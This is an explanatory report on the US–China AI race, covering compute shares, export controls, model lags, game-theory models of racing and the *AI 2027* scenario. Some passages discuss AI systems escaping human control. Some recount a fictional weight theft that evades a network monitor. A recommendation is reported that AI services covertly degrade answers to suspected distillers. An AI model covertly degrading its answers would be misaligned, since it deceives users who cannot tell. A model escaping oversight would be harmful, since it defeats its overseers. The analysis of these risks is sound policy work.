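# The US–China AI race: how it escalates, why cyber retaliation may fail, and what a treaty to slow computing growth would need

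## The two competitors and what they compete for

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and each treats the other as its main rival. Private companies do most of the building, led in the United States by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) lists seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Both governments support their own companies and restrict what may cross the border. Both also expect AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, which *Beyond the Benchmarks* (JPMorganChase, 2026) treats as the central stakes of the contest. Some forecasters see a larger prize in superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, which they think could arrive within a few years.

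### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Building one takes algorithms, data, skilled staff and compute, which means the chips, datacentres and electricity that train and run AI systems. During training, the chips pass enormous amounts of data through the model, measure its errors, and adjust the numbers inside it, called weights, to reduce those errors. The finished weights are stored in computer files, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it.

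A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, and the total number in a training run measures its size. A run of 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), and frontier runs are far larger.

Algorithms determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a US House committee in April, described how Chinese companies get more out of their limited supply of chips. They favour designs that switch on only part of the model for each fragment of text, and they store the model's numbers at lower precision. Developers publish many such methods but keep others to themselves. A rival who obtained these algorithmic secrets could train an equally good model with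 fewer chips. Data can also make up for scarce compute. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities with less compute.

Compute is the easiest of these inputs for outsiders to count. An employee can leave a company with a method in their head, but chips are made in factories, pass through customs and use a great deal of power. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026), and large datacentres are visible from space. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the computing power of a datacentre in Inner Mongolia belonging to the Chinese technology company Huawei. It combined satellite images, a model of how much power the visible cooling equipment can support, company disclosures, and data on which chips Huawei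 could have obtained. The estimate was about 81,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit that expresses processing power as a multiple of that of the H100, a chip the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

### Who has the chips

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate draws on customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. According to an older Epoch figure, China had 15% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, but the two figures measure different things, so they do not show that China's share fell.

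All estimates of Chinese compute are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own numbers for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because information about them is scarce. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a total near two million. That is about 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports for the world, close to the customs-based share. Neither total for China shows how much compute Chinese companies can use, because they also rent chips in other countries, and Epoch AI left rented chips out of its smuggling estimate.

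American export controls account for part of the imbalance. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. It later loosened them only for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from the same generation as the H100. After a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it, and in January 2026 the government began reviewing applications case by case, subject to security conditions and a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, withheld permission for large imports. In November some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Two days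 later a new American rule took effect. The BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, said the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the restrictions by renting chips abroad. Datacentres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China now need a licence for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies there.

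China has responded by making its own chips. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but pushed China to try harder, which may speed up its chipmaking in the long run. China's output is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Each Nvidia chip is also much more powerful, so the totals are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. That puts Huawei's output at under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range. Including other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, which planned 500,000 chips for the year, would not change the comparison much.

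Huawei is most constrained by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. It has been drawing on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch expects to run out this year. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Imported chips could therefore matter more than domestic production over the next two years. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

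### How far apart the models are

The gap between the models is surprisingly narrow given how wide the compute gap is. Analysts usually measure it in months, by asking how long ago an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The strongest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. When its weights came out on 4 November 2026, its score on a broad index of tests matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since.

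Other comparisons find a wider gap. Epoch AI compared all Chinese models with the American frontier on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports how open models perform on that index and, separately, on hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 tests and separates the tests with public questions from the tests with private ones.

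| Models behind the frontier | Period or date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, broad index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight model, hacking skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, capabilities index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| All Chinese models, capabilities index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Epoch AI |
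| Open models, public tests | After January 2025 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open models, private tests | After January 2025 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between public and private tests probably matters most here. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public test questions, which inflates its scores. Private tests avoid this, but readers have to trust whoever runs them. The forum discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* raised this concern about an estimate that Chinese models are about eight months behind, associated with a May 2026 evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. One participant noted that an uncharitable reader could see a government reporting that its own country's models do best on tests only it can run.

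The estimated gap also depends on how analysts calculate it. Models arrive every few weeks or months and seldom have identical scores, so an analyst must either compare the follower with the frontier model just above or just below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' records. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers the curves. Some reports give the gap in scores instead of months. Caixin Global (2026), for example, relayed a finding from Stanford's AI Index in April that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. A small difference in scores can still take months to close. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

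Part of China's capability comes from the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China produces with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in its research. A follower that relies on the leader in this way may stay three months behind for years and still be unable to close the gap alone. The size of China's reliance is disputed. Chan regards the distillation campaigns as serious but not enough to explain Chinese progress, and points to Chinese research that American scientists recognise as original.

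### Why a few months could matter

A lead of three to eight months may matter more in AI than in most industries, where it would be worth some sales, because AI systems can do AI research. They already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. If better models speed up research, the leading company benefits first and builds its next model sooner.

Suppose an American company is six months ahead, and its models then double its rate of progress while its Chinese competitor continues at the old rate. A year later, the American company has made two years' worth of progress and the competitor one, so the lead has grown from six months' worth to eighteen. This example leaves out what helps the follower, which will have similar tools a few months later and can meanwhile use whatever the leader sells or fails to protect. Whether the lead widens depends on how much AI speeds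 up research and how quickly the results reach the follower.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate led the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 US–China race scenario *AI 2027*, to change its forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will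 arrive before 2028.

The forecast deserves attention, but it changed a lot on little evidence. In August, the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its dates had barely changed, and even the member who expected the fastest progress gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The METR report was the largest single reason for the later change, and it concerns only one company. The group's record is also mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

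Chip supply is one reason to be more sceptical of rapid progress. Leading companies have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole because others held most of the AI chips. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that this cannot last. Within a few years the top companies may hold a much larger share of the total, and their growth will then depend on how fast factories can make new chips, with investment already approaching $1 trillion a year. The argument is sound, but a limit that arrives in a few years would do little to prevent a sharp acceleration in 2027. Limited chip supply also favours America, since automated researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments.

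### Adoption as a separate contest

China's government may not be trying to win this race. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They want AI used in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, which is the purpose of the state's "AI Plus" initiative. According to JPMorganChase, the United States expects the most capable models to bring lasting advantage, while China expects more from wide use, low prices and machines such as robots.

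Open weights fit the Chinese bet. A company that gives its model away earns less from it directly, but developers around the world can adapt it and run it on their own computers. By April 2026 Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. American companies also publish weights. By Raschka's measure, their best open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

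China's commitment to this strategy is harder to judge. Chan attributes the strategy partly to shortages of chips and capital, so China might change it if it had more of either, and he notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching general intelligence. Remler observes that the current Five-Year Plan promotes AI adoption and also puts AI first among "frontier technologies". He also thinks Washington pays too much attention to who is ahead. Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations, which endangers the United States whether or not American models are better.

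## Why each side keeps racing

Both governments could prefer slower AI development and still end up racing, because each has to decide without knowing what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, can show when this happens. In the simplest model, the United States and China each choose either to race, which means trying to reach superintelligence first, or to hold back.

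### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Winning the race is worth 100 to a country, an even outcome is worth 50, and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe, such as people losing control of a superintelligent system, is worth −100 to both countries, whichever caused it. If both hold back, there is no winner and no catastrophe, so each gets 50. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning, so each also gets 50 on average.

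The chance of catastrophe is q if one country races alone and p if both race. Competition leaves less time for safety work, so p is probably higher than q. A country that races alone gets 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it causes a catastrophe, for an average of 100(1 − q) − 100q. This exceeds the 50 from mutual restraint only if q is below 0.25. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0 if the rival succeeds and −100 if the rival causes a catastrophe, for an average of −100q. If both race, each can expect 50(1 − p) − 100p.

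| | q = 0.2, p = 0.3 | q = 0.3, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 each | 50 each |
| One races alone | 60 for the racer, −20 for the other | 40 for the racer, −30 for the other |
| Both race | 5 each | −10 each |

With q at 0.2 and p at 0.3, racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 60 by racing instead of 50. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing instead of −20. China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 5, when each could have had 50 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone cannot solve it, because a country certain that its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

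With q at 0.3 and p at 0.4, each country should do what it expects its rival to do. Racing alone yields only 40, less than mutual restraint, but if the rival races, racing yields −10 and holding back yields −30. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning that neither country can do better by changing course alone. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but with these numbers, each should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will.

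### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a disaster, however large the disaster, would not frighten both sides into stopping if waiting does not make it less likely. The rival will go ahead anyway, and if its system escapes control, both countries suffer equally.

Setting p equal to q in the worked example shows why. Suppose China is racing. The United States gets 50(1 − q) − 100q by racing and −100q by holding back. The catastrophe term, −100q, appears in both and cancels, so racing is better by 50(1 − q). The difference would be the same if the catastrophe were worth −10,000 instead of −100, so its size doesn't affect the decision. Its probability still matters a little, because a likelier catastrophe leaves less chance of enjoying a victory.

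Tan's own model concerns when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first country to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the two countries share its value V, with a fraction S going to the follower. Otherwise, each country loses D in a disaster. Going first is better than going second if V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D. But going first has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which rises with D. The "suicide region" lies between these two thresholds. There, a country deploys a system even though it expects to end up worse off, because it expects coming second to be even worse.

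Suppose the follower gets nothing, deployment costs 10 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. A country will then deploy once the system is worth 12.5, whether a disaster would cause a loss of 100 or 1,000. But deployment is worthwhile only above 37.5 in the first case and 262.5 in the second. A larger disaster therefore widens the suicide region, the range of values at which a country deploys even though deployment isn't worthwhile.

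Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, because the threat of retaliation restrains its rival too. The disaster then counts only against striking and does not cancel out. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth 37.5 to justify the risk if the loss from a failed strike were 100, and 262.5 if the loss were 1,000. In a passage quoted in the 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the commentator Hunter Ash argues that a country can keep nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence may amount to using it. A country that held back from building one would have nothing to retaliate with.

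Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. If a country believes its own system would be safer than its rival's, deploying first seems to reduce the danger. This incentive, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", grows with the severity of the possible disaster. In the example, suppose the country thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, the country would deploy even a worthless system to stop its rival from going first. Tan also doubts that a smaller accident would make the two sides more cautious, unless it led them to change the rewards for winning or the penalties for unsafe deployment.

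Tan's algebra is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that one country is about to deploy. Tan compares deploying first with deploying second and leaves out the case in which neither country deploys yet, even though more time for safety research makes the system safer in the same model. Tan models a race already under way and contrasts the result with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the choice before a race begins. They found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

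In the worked example, too, the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal to a country whose rival is holding back. Racing alone is the better choice if q is below 0.25 when catastrophe is worth −100, but only if q is below 0.05 when it is worth −900. Against a racing rival, the size of the catastrophe cancels out exactly only if a second racer adds no risk. If q is 0.3 and p is 0.4, holding back becomes the better choice once catastrophe is worse than −300.

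### How self-interest could favour restraint

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple rule for when mutual restraint is stable. If winning is a gain of W and catastrophe a loss of D, both compared with nobody building superintelligence, then building alone is better than restraint only when the chance of catastrophe is below W / (W + D). This limit is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. In the worked example, winning gains 50 compared with mutual restraint and catastrophe loses 150, so the limit is 25%.

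This rule does not include the value of losing, so fear of a rival's victory cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. However, a country with that fear must be surer of its rival's restraint before holding back. In the worked example, the required confidence would rise from 67% to about 86% if losing were as bad as catastrophe.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Each of two states either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses adds no risk but is less likely to beat a racing rival. They based the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. They measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For evenly matched states, their formulas give the thresholds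 below.

| Assumptions | Mutual pause becomes stable above | Mutual racing stops being stable above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30% of the prize, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the harm from a catastrophe is below the figure in the middle column, both states race. Between that figure and the higher one, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above the higher figure, each pauses whatever the other does. Uncertainty favours pausing because neither side can count on winning by sprinting.

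A large lead can cause the leader to pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it has little other hope of catching up. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states follow the same policy. Under the formulas, the leader then pauses and the laggard races if catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The United States could be in the leader's position because it has a much larger supply of compute.

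The model uses the word "moratorium" loosely, since a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, and does so with no risk of catastrophe. Pausing would look less attractive if it meant giving up the chance to get there first, or if some risk remained after the extra safety work. The model also stops when one side wins, although the loser might still build a dangerous system. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the work for general readers by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether today's conditions favour a moratorium as a separate question.

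### What a winner would risk

Other arguments against racing concern the dangers to the winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and losing human control of AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two. Losing control is a new risk, and it would threaten the winner as much as the loser.

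*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against the race from its supporters' own premises. They assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. But a rival government that understood this would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat any army would also endanger its owner if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would hold enormous power over their own country, perhaps enough to end democratic government.

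Katzke and Futerman therefore put a low value on winning. In their table of payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. This is an assurance game in which both states very strongly prefer mutual restraint. But they chose the numbers to express their argument and did not estimate them. Their point about concentrated power may also not persuade every government. Leaders who expect to control the system themselves could count that power as a benefit, and a ruling party that already faces few checks would have less to fear from their removal.

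*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes the payoffs one argument at a time. Only the order of the numbers in each column matters.

| Payoff to one country | Race supporters' view | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting the winner's advantage | After adding gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
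| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers alone do not change either country's best choice in the table, because racing is still better whatever the rival does. Doubts about the winner's advantage make racing alone no better than mutual restraint, and the gains from cooperation then make mutual restraint clearly better. The table may understate the dangers, because it includes them only when both countries race, and a country racing alone would run some of the same risks.

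The doubts about the winner's advantage are partly convincing. A country with vastly better AI might dominate a rival, but a small lead might not be enough. The leader would also have to stay ahead long enough to turn software into weapons, and meanwhile its rival could steal the model or sabotage the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that rapid self-improvement by AI could create a much larger lead, but they argue that such speed would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control.

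### The case for winning first

The best case for racing is that the dangers are real but losing would be worse. If superintelligence brings lasting dominance, a hostile government that reached it first could impose its rule on other countries permanently. A government might reasonably accept some additional risk of catastrophe to prevent that. Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports this reasoning. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned above all with its own survival would then build superintelligence.

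A lead could also give a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. He thought a treaty between close rivals would be very unstable because each would have so much to gain by breaking it. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI development might also slow progress on safety.

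In the worked example, these arguments imply that q, the chance of catastrophe, depends on who is racing. Suppose it is 10% if a careful country races alone and 40% if its careless rival does. The careful country's expected value is then 80 if it races alone and −40 if its rival does. If it is right about its rival, holding back is a poor way to avoid catastrophe.

The plan needs a lead long enough to allow a safety pause, and such a lead may be hard to get and keep. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival has reason to attack if it can see it is losing. If it thinks it can still win, it will keep the race too close for a pause. Most current estimates put Chinese models three to ten months behind American ones. Using half of a six-month lead for safety would give three months, and nobody knows whether that would be enough. Racing also gives safety researchers less time. If it doubles the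 speed of development, they have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one arrives.

Rendall and colleagues question the plan's political assumptions. For the plan to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war and then accept American terms, or the United States would have to be able to overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. Washington would also have to use its lead for safety. The Trump administration seeks global dominance in AI, but Rendall and colleagues think it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

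### Which beliefs decide the matter

Whether racing is the better choice depends on how bad catastrophe would be, as well as how likely it is. In the worked example, someone who puts q at 15% should favour racing, because that is below the 25% limit. But the example assumes the gap between losing and catastrophe is only as large as the gap between winning and losing, which is mild if the catastrophe is human extinction. If q is 15%, mutual restraint becomes the better outcome once catastrophe is worse than about −233. That threshold falls to −400 at 10% and −2,400 at 2%.

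According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, two of the people building these systems, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. Anyone who shares that estimate and thinks extinction is several times worse than defeat should prefer mutual restraint to winning the race, and for them the obstacle to an agreement is whether they can trust the other side to keep it.

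Both governments would have to see it that way, because one government's confidence in its own safety work is enough to start a race. Suppose the United States puts q at 0.1 and p at 0.2, while China puts them at 0.3 and 0.4. The United States then expects a payoff of 80 from racing alone and will race whatever China does. China would prefer mutual restraint, but once it expects the United States to race, it does better by racing too.

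The evidence on what governments believe about AI risk is mixed. Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern is growing, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. Both predate the current American administration. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control over AI in a speech, though a speech reveals little about how much risk his government would accept.

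A smaller gap between the winner's and loser's shares also weakens the incentive to race. If the winner got 70 and the loser 30, instead of 100 and 0, racing alone would be worthwhile only when q was below about 0.12. A country that held back while its rival raced would also lose less. Tan proposes sharing the prize for this reason. In the earlier example of Tan's model, where the harm from a disaster is set at 100, promising the follower 40% would delay deployment until the two countries' combined expected benefit outweighed their combined risk. The promise would be hard to enforce, though, because a winner with overwhelming power could break it. A belief that the technology will spread quickly through theft, published research or competition weakens the case for racing more, because that spread does not depend on the winner's goodwill.

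The rival's intentions matter most in an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, but they think such certainty is unrealistic. In 2025 they argued that no full race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their weights. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still doubted that China was racing to superintelligence, which fits Chan's account that Chinese policy puts adoption ahead of general intelligence. They also took the loosening of American controls on H200 chips as a sign that Washington was not racing consistently. These observations are weaker evidence about the future, since governments can change course and might keep a serious project secret. In November the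 United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

Each government has to judge the other partly by what its leaders and companies say in public. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Amodei has called on democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority. If such statements persuade Chinese leaders that the United States is racing, China has a reason to race too, even if it would have preferred not to.

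## How rivalry turns into confrontation

The best-known account of how the AI race could lead to a military crisis is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast that describes the coming years month by month. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The writers chose 2027 as the single most likely year for the main events, though they thought a later date more likely than not. They also consider the events after 2026 much less certain than the earlier ones. In the story, the leading American company is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

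The story starts from conditions close to the real ones. In its version of mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and China's best models are about six months behind. One large difference is that the fictional Chinese government has begun to merge the country's AI research into a single project led by DeepCent, while real Chinese developers still compete with each other.

| Step in *AI 2027* | Closest real event by December 2026 |
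|---|---|
| China steals the weights of the best American model | Distillation and trade-secret cases, but no known theft of frontier weights |
| The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent | None known |
| Both countries move forces around Taiwan | None known to be linked to AI |
| Washington tightens chip controls | New rules and blacklistings in November 2026 |
| The Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese datacentres | None known |
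| Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan over its chip factories | None known |
| China seeks an arms control treaty and gets nowhere | The two governments agree to hold talks on AI |

### Stealing the model

In the story, China steals a model because it has too few chips to catch up by itself. Its leaders expect to succeed only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They can steal the current model or wait for a better one that may be harder to steal. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms.

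The thieves use an insider's credentials to take control of about 25 servers that run the model, and extract the keys that protect its weights. The weights total about three terabytes, so each server sends only about 100 gigabytes. This takes a couple of minutes at just under one gigabyte per second, and the traffic is small compared with the datacentre's normal traffic. The whole operation takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors the network notices an unusual transfer too late to stop the theft.

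Better security could stop this chain of events at the start. For example, if OpenBrain had limited all outgoing traffic from these servers to ten megabytes per second, copying the weights would have taken three and a half days. RAND, an American research institute, grades AI companies' security from SL1, which keeps out amateurs, to SL5, which can withstand the most capable states. OpenBrain has reached only SL3, which is enough to keep out leading criminal groups. In their summary of the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that no American AI project was on course to be secure against state theft by 2027.

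The known espionage cases are less serious than the theft of a trained model. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Trade secrets can save a rival months of research, but the rival still has to train its own model. The lack of a public case of model theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because states have good reason to hide a successful theft and victims may not notice or report one.

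### The dispute over distillation

The main real dispute is over distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer can collect those answers through ordinary accounts, without breaking into a datacentre. But it gains only some of the stronger model's abilities, so distillation is much less valuable than stealing the weights.

Accusations have become more specific. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, traces them to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own accusations in early 2026, and the White House followed in April. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation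 Campaigns* (2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu).

According to the agencies, the six companies made millions of requests and extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. To get round American companies' restrictions on Chinese users, they allegedly sent requests through cloud providers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

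The advisory offers better support for the claim that distillation was widespread than for the claim that Chinese progress depends on it. It lists the models that each company allegedly copied, but the opening summary and company accounts do not measure how much the copying improved the Chinese models. The agencies also say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, in which case the stated period is wrong.

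The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which, as The Next Web noted in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), is a weaker charge than that Beijing directed them. This matters for escalation because a government that merely tolerated its companies' behaviour might see retaliation as an unprovoked attack, though it might reasonably expect retaliation for a theft it had ordered.

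China rejected the charges. A foreign ministry spokesperson told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies disguised who they were and broke the terms of service.

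The American response so far has mostly been better defences. One of the agencies' recommendations is closer to sabotage. They advised AI companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. The Next Web objected that an innocent customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it.

The defences seem to be working. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This success may also be dangerous, because the harder it becomes for Chinese developers to imitate American models or rent American chips, the more they would gain from stolen weights. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026,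 Yusuf Mahmood called the methods of taking American AI "inherently escalatory" and expected them eventually to involve substantial help from China's security services.

### From theft to retaliation

In *AI 2027*, the President answers the theft with cyberattacks meant to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because DeepCent has disconnected its main datacentre from outside networks. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan to show resolve. The President has a clear motive for the cyberattacks, since disruption delays China's use of the stolen model. The military moves are harder to explain, because research on cyber conflict has found that cyberattacks seldom lead to military responses.

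In *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), Valeriano and Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states and found that only 20 had fought each other in cyberspace, mostly in minor incidents. Even during a war, cyberattacks and fighting can proceed separately. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Kostyuk and Zhukov compared 1,841 cyberattacks with 26,289 military operations in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016 and found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting.

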